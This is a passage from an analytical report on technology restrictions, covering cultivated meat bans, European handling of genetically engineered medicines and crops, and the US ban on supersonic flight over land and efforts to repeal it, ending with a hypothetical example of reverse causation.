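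The deal protected users better than it protected the owner. ByteDance gave up control of the American app, though it kept the advertising and shopping business. It is hard to tell how much the users' interests influenced Trump, because he had other reasons to keep TikTok running. He credited it with helping him win young voters, and he was bargaining with China over trade.

### Cultivated meat

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in tanks instead of slaughtering animals. Researchers produced the first example in 2013. In 2019 the consultancy Kearney predicted that cultivated meat would supply 35 percent of the world's meat by 2040, and in 2021 another consultancy, McKinsey, suggested that sales could reach $25 billion by 2030.

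Investment in cultivated meat fell sharply after 2022. According to RFD-TV's *Investments in cultivated meat were down significantly in 2023*, yearly funding peaked at $989 million and was still $807 million in 2022, but fell to $177 million in 2023. Funding was $139 million in 2024 and $73.9 million in 2025, when AI companies took nearly half of all private investment in startups worldwide, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. GFI may count companies differently, however. Without one atypical deal, the 2024 total would have been only $84 million, according to AgFunderNews' *There are ‘no silver bullets to fill funding gaps in cultivated meat’*.

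Investors have put $3.4 billion into cultivated meat since 2016, but sales remain tiny. By early 2026 only seven companies had permission to sell it, and people could buy it only in Singapore, the United States and Australia. The first American grocer to stock it did so for a limited time in 2025.

Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, and Indiana and Texas adopted two-year moratoriums. South Dakota became the eighth state to restrict it, with a five-year moratorium from July 2026, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*. *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, in Food and Beverage Litigation and Regulatory Update, reports that the governor had earlier vetoed a permanent ban because he objected to outlawing a lawful, federally regulated food. Legislators in seven other states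 declined to advance bans in 2025.

Upside Foods, a California company with federal approval to sell its cultivated chicken, sued to overturn Florida's ban on cultivated meat, arguing that federal poultry inspection law overrides it. On March 23, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban. Judge Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc versus Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, reasoned that Florida had not regulated the company's ingredients, premises or operations, so the federal law did not apply. Upside is still pursuing a separate claim about interstate trade in the lower court, and its lawyer told WUSF, in *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026), that the case was far from over. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, have also challenged the Texas moratorium. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured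 meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicted that Florida's success in court would encourage bans in other states.

Nobody was making cultivated meat in Florida when legislators banned it, and Upside had no plans to start. But according to Brasher, the ban's supporters cited the threat to the state's commercial agriculture. This fits Comin and Hobijn's model, in which established producers lobby against a newcomer. The farmers had existing sales to defend, and forecasts that cultivated meat would take a third of the market may have helped alarm them.

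Investment in cultivated meat fell by more than three-quarters in 2023, before any state had banned it, so the bans did not cause the first collapse in funding. They may still make a recovery harder. Katie Kam, who founded the only cultivated meat startup based in Texas, told The Texas Tribune that she feared the state's moratorium would deter investors who were already hesitant.

### Users, voters and substitutes

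Realized value predicts what happened to these three products better than anticipated value does. Saccharin and TikTok had millions of users and stayed available, while eight states banned cultivated meat despite billions of dollars of investment and forecasts of a huge market. But the number of voters affected by each ban would predict the same outcomes. Separating the two explanations would require cases such as a very profitable product with few users, or one that many people want but nobody has yet.

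AIDS patients in the 1980s helped to win faster drug approval, although there were relatively few of them and many had never taken the drugs they wanted. This suggests that people who expect to benefit from a technology can be a strong political force before they have used it, if they have a great deal at stake. The early biotechnology firms were also motivated mostly by expected profits, but the agency in charge already wanted to relax the rules they opposed.

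Existing users don't always win either. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, the Indian government banned TikTok, which about 200 million Indians used. The ban was still in force five years later, and many of those users had moved to Instagram and YouTube. Like Americans who gave up cyclamate, they could switch to something similar. When a product is banned, its users lose only the difference between it and the next best one, so they may fight for it much less hard than its sales suggest.

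Dieters' lack of a good substitute helps explain why Congress protected saccharin in 1977, although Congress continued to protect it after aspartame became available in diet drinks in 1983. A lack of substitutes doesn't explain why TikTok survived in the United States, since Americans could have moved to Instagram and YouTube as Indians did. TikTok more likely survived because the president wanted to keep it and could do so by not enforcing the law.

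## Europe's two responses to genetic engineering: medicines and enzymes accepted, food crops rejected

Europeans accepted medicines and food enzymes from genetically engineered microbes but rejected most food from genetically engineered crops. The contrast is a good test of the commercial explanation because the products differ but the technique, region and decades are the same. Money partly explains the contrast. Livestock farmers needed cheap protein, so Europe kept importing GM soy while most of its governments kept GM crops out of the fields. But money does not explain why cheesemakers took up an engineered enzyme that was never worth much, or why Germany's large seed companies could not sell GM seed to German farmers.

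### The legal split of 1990

On April 23, 1990, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted two laws on engineered organisms. The Council of the European Communities' *Directive 1990/219* (1990) covered "contained use", such as growing engineered bacteria in a factory tank. An operator had to notify the authorities before first using engineered microbes at a site, and needed their consent for high-risk operations.

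*Directive 1990/220* (1990) covered "deliberate release", which includes planting engineered crops. The Council reasoned that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. Developers had to assess the risks before every release and move from containment to open fields step by step. They also needed a Community authorization to sell the product. A company selling engineered seed therefore depended on a vote of governments from across Europe, while one that made a drug with bacteria mainly had to satisfy the authorities where its factory stood and get the usual approval for a medicine.

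The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 on genetically modified food and feed* (2003) later made a similar distinction for food. It requires authorization and a label for food made "from" an engineered organism, but not for food made "with" one. Oil from GM soybeans must carry a label even if no laboratory can find altered DNA in it. Cheese needs no label if genetic engineering was used only to make the enzyme that curdled the milk, because the law treats the enzyme as a processing aid. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label either. Shoppers who want to avoid genetic engineering altogether may find this arbitrary, since the oil can contain as little trace of it as the cheese.

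### Insulin and cheese

Engineered insulin was on sale in Europe well before the directives; British regulators approved it in 1982. The bacteria that make the insulin stay in the factory, and patients inject only the purified hormone. Most patients could have continued with insulin from pigs and cattle, so a lack of alternatives does not explain why they accepted the new product.

Opponents delayed the production of engineered insulin in Germany. In 1984 the chemical company Hoechst applied to make insulin with engineered bacteria in Frankfurt. Local residents fought the plant, and in 1989 a court stopped it because Germany had no law on genetic engineering. Parliament passed one the next year, but Hoechst did not begin commercial production until 1998. German patients could use engineered insulin from other manufacturers in the meantime, so the delay hurt Hoechst much more than it hurt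 them.

Chymosin is the enzyme that curdles milk for cheese. Cheesemakers traditionally got it from rennet, an extract of calves' stomachs, so the supply depended on how many calves farmers slaughtered. Around 1990, companies began selling chymosin from microbes that carried the calf gene for it. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favors biotechnology, says 90 percent of cheeses are made with this microbial chymosin. That figure probably fits the United States better than Europe, where some traditional cheeses, including Parmigiano Reggiano, must be made with calf rennet.

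Vegetarians gained a cheese they could eat, but most shoppers would not have noticed any difference. Cheesemakers benefited most, getting a purer and steadier supply of the enzyme. They could switch to it without adding anything to the label that might deter customers.

### How governments turned against the crops

In 1998 European governments approved MON810, a GM maize from the American company Monsanto. It contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalks. Later proposals to let farmers grow GM crops won much less support, according to the vote counts in the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015).

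| Year | Crop | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 2009 | 1507 maize and Bt11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 2014 | 1507 maize | 5 | 19 | 4 |

The EU grew from 15 members to 28 over this period, which accounts for some of the additional opponents. But the share of members in favor fell from two-thirds to less than a fifth.

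Approvals of new GM products stopped soon after the MON810 vote, although no law ordered the halt. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM products. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental law, the American government dated the halt from October 1998. The EU denied that there was a halt. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed in practice between June 1999 and August 2003 (WTO 2006).

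By then the halt was over. The EU had approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004, after its new labeling rules took effect. The panel ruled on delays and national bans, not on whether GM food was safe, and its ruling did little to speed up approvals. In the *Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report*, written for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), Cohen (2007) counted nine GM products approved since 1998 and more than 35 still waiting.

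Several governments also banned MON810 from their own fields. At first they had to claim evidence of a serious risk, but a 2015 directive let them restrict or prohibit GM crops for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use. Nineteen of the 28 EU members did so, although Belgium and the United Kingdom did so for only part of their territory. Spain was among the nine that did not, as Guerrero (2025) reports in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, another USDA study.

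MON810 is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may grow. In 2013 they planted about 149,000 hectares of it, or 1.5 percent of the EU's maize, including 137,000 hectares in Spain. Guerrero expected almost 70,000 hectares in Spain in 2025 and attributed the remaining 5 percent of the EU total to Portugal. But Inf'OGM (2024), a French publication critical of GM crops, found that Portuguese plantings had already fallen almost to zero.

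Most of Spain's MON810 maize is grown in the Ebro valley, where the corn borer is a constant problem. Farmers elsewhere have little reason to grow it. Drought has reduced Spain's total maize area, but it can't explain the whole decline in MON810, because MON810's share of Spanish maize also fell, from 32 percent in 2014 to 16 percent in 2022, according to Inf'OGM. Demand for this crop is therefore limited even where it is legal. But MON810 dates from the 1990s and has a single useful trait, so its sales are a poor measure of what farmers would pay for newer GM crops.

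Romanian farmers had stronger grounds for complaint because, unlike American users of saccharin and TikTok, they lost a product they already relied on. They had grown large amounts of GM soy, but the EU had not approved the crop for planting, and The Pig Site's *US Raises Concerns over EU Stance on GM Food and Feed* reports that production ended when Romania joined in 2007. Romania's government presumably valued EU membership far more than one crop.

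### Opinion polls and purchases

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found in the 1990s that Europeans were more favorable to using biotechnology for medicine than for food. Interviewers asked whether each use was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. They described the medical use as putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines or vaccines, such as insulin for people with diabetes, and the food use as making food higher in protein, keep longer or taste different.

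In the survey published in October 2010, 23 percent of respondents agreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged, and 61 percent disagreed. Nearly two-thirds approved of gene therapy, at least under strict laws. According to the European Commission's summary, people saw no benefits in GM food and thought it was probably unsafe or even harmful.

The comparison favors medicine, because people asked about insulin think of a serious disease, while people asked about food that keeps longer think of only a small convenience. People's answers to an interviewer may also differ from what they buy. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labeled purée made from GM tomatoes, at a lower price by weight than ordinary tomato purée. It sold well for about two years, but sales then fell as the public controversy grew, and the stores dropped it in 1999.

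### GM soy for animal feed

European farmers can't grow enough protein to feed their pigs, poultry and cattle. In the three seasons to 2014–15, the EU used 28.5 million tonnes of soybean meal a year and imported about 97 percent of the soy, according to an industry assessment quoted by Seed World. Most came from countries such as Brazil and Argentina, where nearly all soy farmers plant GM varieties. Senedd Research's *Draft proposals on genetically modified food and feed*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament, valued the EU's yearly imports of GM soy at more than €12 billion.

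Farmers could buy non-GM soy, but it cost about €40 a tonne more on long-term contracts and up to €100 more for immediate delivery. Feed accounts for roughly a third of the value of EU livestock production, so these premiums matter. In France, Germany, Hungary and Poland, which all later banned growing GM crops, soybean meal supplied 32 percent of the protein that livestock consumed and 44 percent of the lysine, an amino acid that animals need to grow.

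In April 2015 the Commission proposed to let governments prohibit GM food and feed too. The feed industry campaigned hard against this. In FeedNavigator's *'There has been zero economic impact assessment'* (2015), an industry representative said the effect on livestock farming would be "catastrophic" and predicted foreclosures and job losses. In October the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75, with 38 abstentions, according to The Poultry Site's *EU Parliament Rejects National Bans on GM Feed* (2015).

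Senedd Research reports that campaigners against GM food also disliked the proposal, because they feared that courts would strike down any bans, so the vote was not simply a victory for the feed industry. Governments' earlier actions are better evidence than the vote. By 2015 nine had used emergency powers to stop farmers from growing MON810, but only one had used them against GM food or feed. Planet Ark's *European lawmakers reject national bans on GM food, feed imports* (2015) reported that the health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, called it a "very paradoxical situation" that citizens were skeptical while livestock farmers depended on GM imports.

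The approval procedure also helped. To approve or reject a GM product, governments need the votes of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Between 2003 and 2015 they never reached that majority, either for or against a product. The decision then passed to the Commission, which could not legally postpone it indefinitely and had no scientific grounds for refusing products that the EU's food safety agency considered safe. A government could therefore vote against GM feed to please its citizens, knowing that its farmers would probably get the feed anyway.

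This trade continues. Brazil alone sent the EU 11.7 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025, according to S&P Global. In June 2026, the Commission renewed its approval of products from a GM maize in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026).

### Commercial value and its rivals

Several explanations fit some of these products but not others.

| Product | Outcome in Europe | Clear benefit to patients or shoppers? | Open release in Europe? | Easy to replace? |
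|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered insulin | Accepted | Yes | No | Mostly, with animal insulin |
| Engineered chymosin | Accepted | Little | No | Partly, as calf rennet was scarce |
| GM soy for feed | Accepted | Indirect, through cheaper meat | No | No |
| GM ingredients in food | Almost absent from shops | Little | No | Yes |
| GM crops in fields | Rejected by most governments | Little | Yes | Yes |

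Commercial value explains the imports of GM feed well only if it means what particular buyers would lose without the technology, rather than the size of the industry that sells it. Rehder (2018), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, describes Germany as having world-class developers of GM seed, no commercial GM crops and a livestock industry that consumes large amounts of GM soy. The seed companies could earn money abroad, so a restriction at home cost them only part of their market. If GM soy imports had been restricted too, German pig farmers could not have avoided higher feed prices so easily.

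Chymosin was worth much less than seed or soy, yet it spread with little trouble. Hardly anyone tried to restrict the enzyme, so its spread is consistent with the claim that valuable technologies are harder to restrict. But it shows that a product can win acceptance without a large industry to fight for it.

A visible benefit to consumers helps explain why Europe accepted insulin, but not why it accepted chymosin and rejected GM soy, since both mostly benefit businesses. The tomato purée suggests that a lower price could attract shoppers for a while but not keep them once the controversy grew.

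Containment explains more of the cases. Engineered bacteria stay in tanks, and the soy grows on another continent, whereas maize in a European field can shed pollen on a neighbor's crop. But containment can't explain why GM ingredients disappeared from the shops, because processed foods such as tomato purée can't reproduce. Labeling and the availability of substitutes explain that better. Guerrero reports that most Spanish food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them. They could usually replace a little soy or maize in a recipe at low cost, while feed makers would have had to replace their main source of protein. Labels also affect feed less, because the farmer who buys it sees them but the person who eats the meat doesn't.

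Many people also blame Europe's rejection of GM food on distrust after the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease". British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected people. The first shipments of GM soy reached Europe that autumn. Distrust over BSE may explain why official assurances about GM food persuaded so few people, but it doesn't explain the differences between countries very well. Austria banned a GM maize in 1997, four years before it found its first case of BSE, while Britain, which had by far the most cases, was more favorable to GM crops.

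Austria's organized opposition to GM crops and food was unusually broad. Krautgartner (2020), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, lists environmental groups, farmers' organizations, food processors and retailers among the campaigners. In Becker's terms, these groups could produce a lot of political pressure, while the people who would have gained from GM crops were mostly foreign seed companies and farmers who had never used them. If the same groups had campaigned against GM feed, Austria's own livestock farmers would have opposed them.

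No single explanation covers all five products, and the best account combines two. Organized opponents won where a product was easy to identify and replace, and failed where an established industry depended on it. With only five cases, though, it is easy to find a combination that fits.

### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

The EU has now relaxed its rules for some crops made with *new genomic techniques*, which are mostly forms of gene editing, a way to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with such techniques fell under the existing GMO rules. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and Parliament and the Council of member governments adopted them on June 17, 2026. The law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, the old rules cover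 gene-edited plants. The Commission has to adopt detailed rules on how developers should submit applications, and it collected comments on them in September 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. In this category, an edit may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number. Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes. A developer may also insert certain longer sequences from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop.

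Once the authorities confirm that a plant belongs in category 1, it is exempt from the GMO rules. Seed bags must carry the label "NGT-1", but food from the plant needs no GM label, and governments can't use the 2015 directive to ban farmers from growing it. Organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers all other plants made with these techniques. They still need authorization and labels, and governments may ban farmers from growing them.

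The law excludes from category 1 any plant designed to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. These traits made GM soy and maize profitable elsewhere. Transgenic plants, which contain genes from species that breeders could not cross with them, stay entirely under the old rules. The lawmakers saw "no indication" that the requirements for such plants needed to change.

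ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European farming and food organizations welcomed the law. The main farm lobby called it a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Opponents quoted by EUbusiness in *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Much of the dispute concerned patents, which could let a few companies control access to new varieties. The law does not ban these patents, but it requires developers to disclose the ones they know of and the Commission to study their effects.

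The rules changed for other reasons besides expected profits. Laboratories often can't distinguish an edited plant from one with a natural mutation, so the old rules were hard to enforce. Lawmakers also thought that edited plants were no riskier than conventional ones and could help farmers cope with drought and disease. Some, such as the low-gluten wheat mentioned in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), may offer shoppers the kind of benefit that earlier GM crops lacked. But the law still restricts older types of GM crops. A company that wants to sell a new transgenic maize to European farmers must use the same procedure that has approved so few crops for planting, and most of its potential customers live in countries that could ban the maize even after approval.

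## Civil supersonic flight: a weak market and a ban on flying over land

Monsanto could sell its maize in the Americas while European governments kept it out of their fields, but the makers of supersonic airliners had no such second market. Only two airlines bought Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and the American ban of 1973 closed the world's largest domestic air market to supersonic flight. Either Concorde's running costs would have ruined its sales even without the ban, or the ban took away routes whose revenue could have paid for better aircraft. The order of events favors the first explanation for Concorde but is much weaker evidence about the later aircraft that nobody built.

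### Why speed is loud and expensive

An aircraft flying faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, creates shock waves along its length. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), these usually merge on their way down into two sudden rises in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a *sonic boom*, which sounds like a crack or a clap of thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, rather than happening only once as it passes Mach 1. A Concorde crossing the United States at full speed would therefore have trailed a boom from coast to coast, over a strip roughly 50 miles wide.

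Shock waves also add drag. The wings of a Boeing 747 produce about 17 pounds of lift for every pound of drag, but Concorde's produced about 7 at Mach 2, so it needed more than twice as much thrust to hold up the same weight. Its engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, although it flew more than twice as far in that hour. Concorde therefore used about twice as much fuel as an early 747 to carry a ton one mile. It also weighed about twice as much per seat, partly because of the fuel it carried, and in practice it burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger.

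### Concorde's costs and sales

When Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, they expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. It ended up costing more than £1 billion. Concorde carried its first passengers in 1976 and halved the flight time between New York and London (National Geographic, *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back*, 2026).

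The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including six for development and testing. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ordered nine and later took the other five production aircraft for token sums. Concorde had about 100 seats, compared with more than 350 in an early 747, so each passenger had to cover a much larger share of the cost of a flight. Fares began about 20 percent above first class, and by the late 1990s a return ticket between London and New York cost around $10,000.

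Enough people paid such fares for British Airways to make an operating profit on Concorde from the 1980s, mainly on the New York route. But the airline had paid very little for its aircraft, and taxpayers never recovered the cost of developing them. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Flights resumed the next year, but demand was weak and maintenance was getting more expensive. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

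### The cancelled American aircraft and the 1973 ban

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport in 1963, with the government paying most of the development cost. Boeing won the contract with a design for an airliner that would carry more than 200 people at Mach 2.7.

Officials already knew that the boom might be a problem. In 1964 Air Force jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months so that the FAA could study how residents reacted. By the end, about a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Aerospace America traces the later ban to complaints that military test flights caused annoyance and damage.

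Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, by 217 votes to 203 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. Opponents worried about noise and damage to the atmosphere, and they also asked why taxpayers should finance an airliner that private investors would not.

The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land in 1970 and adopted it in 1973. The agency said it wanted to prevent booms rather than speed itself, but because researchers could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept, it prohibited all civil flight above Mach 1 over the country without special authorization. In 1978 it also prohibited aircraft flying to or from American airports from creating booms offshore that reached American soil.

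In the 1978 rule, the FAA also announced that it would not certify a new supersonic aircraft that exceeded the takeoff and landing noise limits for ordinary airliners. Concorde was exempt, but a successor would have had to be much quieter around airports even if it flew only over oceans.

### What airlines were supposed to buy

In the late 1960s the FAA, which was managing the American project, forecast sales of about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990 if sonic booms kept them off overland routes, and about 1,200 if they could fly at full speed anywhere. Overland flying therefore accounted for about 700 of the forecast sales, or a little under 60 percent. That share is uncertain because nobody knew how many passengers would pay extra to save two hours on a domestic flight.

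The lower forecast already allowed for a ban over land, yet it was about 35 times the number of Concordes that airlines took. Some of the gap reflects differences between the aircraft, since Boeing's would have had longer range and more than twice as many seats. But the forecast must also have been badly wrong about something other than the ban, most likely the cost of fuel or the number of people willing to pay for speed.

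### Which came first?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Sixteen airlines hold options to buy 74 Concordes. |
| April 1970 | The FAA proposes a ban on supersonic flight over land. |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for Boeing's aircraft. |
| January 1973 | Pan Am and TWA, the leading American international airlines, give up their Concorde options. |
| April 1973 | The American ban takes effect. |
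| October 1973 | An Arab oil embargo begins, and the price of oil roughly quadruples within months. |
| January 1976 | Concorde enters passenger service. |

Concorde's most important foreign customers withdrew before the ban took effect. Pan Am objected to the aircraft's short range, small payload and high operating costs compared with wide-bodied jets such as the 747. Other airlines soon withdrew too, and rising oil prices then hurt Concorde far more than aircraft that used less fuel.

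By January 1973, airlines had known about the proposed ban for almost three years and could see that other governments were likely to restrict sonic booms. Anyone deciding whether to buy Concorde then would have assumed that it could not cross the United States at full speed. The timing of the withdrawals therefore shows that the ban's formal adoption did not cause them, but it does not show that the airlines would have bought Concorde if they had expected to fly it at full speed over land.

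Concorde's record on ocean routes is better evidence. The ban did not stop any airline from flying it between New York and London, probably its best route, but only British Airways did. Air France, which also had very cheap aircraft, dropped its flights to Rio de Janeiro, Caracas and Washington in 1982 and kept only New York as a regular destination. If Concorde had been a good business limited mainly by the ban, more airlines should have wanted it for the routes that remained open.

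The Soviet Union offers a rough test of the overland market because its government let its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fly over land. In November 1977, the state airline, Aeroflot, began using it for passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan. Aeroflot stopped after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde, so its failure mostly shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to make a bad aircraft succeed.

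The case for blaming the ban is stronger for later aircraft. If the manufacturers had sold 200 Concordes instead of 14, the £1.1 billion development cost would have come to £5.5 million per aircraft instead of almost £80 million. They might also have built the improved version they had planned, with quieter engines and longer range, which they abandoned for lack of sales. A larger market would not have reduced the original Concorde's fuel consumption, but it could have funded a successor that burned less fuel.

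Nobody brought a successor into service, and the ban may have discouraged investors from trying, which would be a case of reverse causation. The FAA has issued only four special authorizations since 1973. The first came in 2003, for the rocket plane SpaceShipOne, and the second in 2010, for tests of a Gulfstream business jet. So few authorizations could mean that hardly anyone wanted to build supersonic aircraft, or that companies stayed away because they could not sell them.

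In the 2000s and 2010s another American company, Aerion, designed supersonic business jets and took orders that it valued at more than $11 billion. It closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money to begin production. Its investors had to consider the ban as well as the cost of the aircraft, so Aerion's failure doesn't show how much the ban mattered either.

### The attempt to repeal the ban

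On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency had 180 days, until early December 2025, according to PolicyRisk. It signed its proposal almost seven months after that deadline and took comments until August 17, 2026 (Knobbe Martens, 2026). The ban stays in force until the agency issues a final rule. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to end the ban, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). Congress was still considering the bill in August, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reviewed the changes.

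The FAA proposes to replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom. An operator could fly faster than sound if the boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 20 times that limit.

An aircraft can meet the limit through *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, its shock waves bend upward as they enter the warmer air and never reach the ground. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company developing a supersonic airliner, demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with its small test aircraft, the XB-1.

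But Mach cutoff usually works only up to a speed between Mach 1.1 and 1.3, depending on the weather. Cruising at Mach 1.2 instead of an ordinary Mach 0.85 would save about an hour and a quarter on the 2,475 miles between New York and Los Angeles, ignoring wind, climb and descent. Mach 1.7 would save about two and a quarter hours, so airlines using Mach cutoff would recover little more than half of the time saving they lost to the ban.

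The new rule also won't be enough to put an airliner into service. The FAA still has to set takeoff and landing noise limits, and it doesn't expect anyone to apply for certification of a new aircraft until it does. Flights to other countries would face those countries' restrictions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, doesn't expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031.

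### Quieter booms and the X-59

NASA is testing another way to fly over land. Its X-59 has a long, thin nose and a shape that keeps shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on June 5, 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and height NASA plans to use over towns.

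By its 25th flight, on August 21, the X-59 was handling much as computer models had predicted. But NASA (2026) explained that nobody had yet measured its thump, because ordinary booms from the jet accompanying it drowned out the sound. Aviation Week reported that the sound measurements would start in late 2026 at the earliest and take about nine months. NASA will fly over communities and ask residents what they think only after those measurements are finished.

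On that timetable, the survey results will arrive after June 2027, the executive order's deadline for the FAA to finish its noise standards. The FAA's current proposal would not allow a thump above 0.11 pounds per square foot, however mild it sounded. If residents accept the X-59's thump, a later rule could let airliners fly at full speed over land, which would restore much more of the lost market than Mach cutoff can.

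### Boom's orders and its turbines

Boom plans to build Overture, an airliner with 60 to 80 seats that would cruise at Mach 1.7. United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15 and American Airlines agreed in 2022 to buy 20, provided the aircraft meets their requirements. Orders and options, including 20 options held by Japan Airlines, total 130. All three airlines made their commitments while the ban was in force. Boom then planned for Overture to fly supersonically over oceans and just below the speed of sound over land, so the company evidently thought it could sell aircraft even if the ban remained.

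Developing Overture will probably cost several billion dollars. To help pay for it, Boom is selling gas turbines to generate electricity for AI data centers, which need a great deal of it. The turbines use the same core as the engine Boom is designing for Overture. In December 2025 Boom raised $300 million and announced an order for 29 turbines from the data center developer Crusoe. In October 2026 it announced a factory to build 2 gigawatts of turbines a year (Boom Supersonic, 2026). The engine core ran for the first time the following month, according to *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026).

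Boom had hoped Overture would be ready for passengers in 2029. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026, "It’s not going to happen in ’29," according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). If the ban had been the main thing deterring investors, the prospect of repeal should have brought in money for the airliner directly. Instead, Boom is relying on turbines for funding, which suggests that the airliner is still hard to finance on its own. But investors may be waiting for a final rule.

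The case for blaming the ban would be stronger if, once overland supersonic flight is legal, airlines paid large deposits for aircraft meant mainly for routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and investors financed those aircraft without subsidies. If Overture sold well but flew almost entirely over oceans, that would suggest the ban had mattered less than the technology. The weak-market explanation would gain support if airlines declined to buy a working aircraft that was allowed to fly at full speed over land.

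Boom's failure alone would be weak evidence of low demand, since a company can run out of money or fail to finish an engine while many customers are waiting. Success in the 2030s would not show that the ban had kept a profitable aircraft out of service in the 1970s, because Overture's designers have lighter materials and more efficient engines than Concorde's did. They also expect to do without the afterburners that made Concorde so loud at takeoff and burned so much fuel.

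## When the restriction itself makes a technology unprofitable

If the American ban on supersonic flight over land scared investors away from supersonic airliners, then the ban partly caused the weak market that seems to explain why it lasted. This is *reverse causation*, in which a restriction makes a technology commercially weak and observers then take that weakness as the reason the restriction lasted.

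The more a technology would earn if it were legal, the harder its makers fight the restriction and the less likely the restriction is to survive. But a restriction also lowers what the technology would earn, because sales stop, investors put their money elsewhere, and engineers lose the practice that makes a product cheaper. AI Impacts points out that costs normally fall fairly predictably as total production rises, as they have for solar and wind power. A technology that companies are not allowed to build misses those savings, which may partly explain the rising construction costs of nuclear plants. A restriction can even prevent people from gathering the evidence that might end it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but that evidence is missing partly because opponents have stopped the experiments.

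### An invented example

Suppose two new technologies could each earn $1 billion a year. After a public scare about both, a legislature bans one of them, chosen by coin toss. The legal technology gets cheaper, and its profits grow by 20 percent a year. The banned technology's engineers leave and rival products improve, so the profits it could earn if it were legal shrink by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that its makers' chance of winning repeal in a given year is 1 percent for every $100 million of potential yearly profit.

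| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of the legal technology | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Potential yearly profit of the banned technology | $1 billion | $590 million | $350 million |
| Chance of repeal in the following year | 10% | 5.9% | 3.5% |

After ten years, the legal technology is worth about 18 times as much as the banned one. The legislature chose which one to ban by flipping a coin, and the ban produced the whole difference in value. A researcher who arrives at that point could easily but wrongly conclude that the legislature was able to ban the technology only because so little money was at stake.

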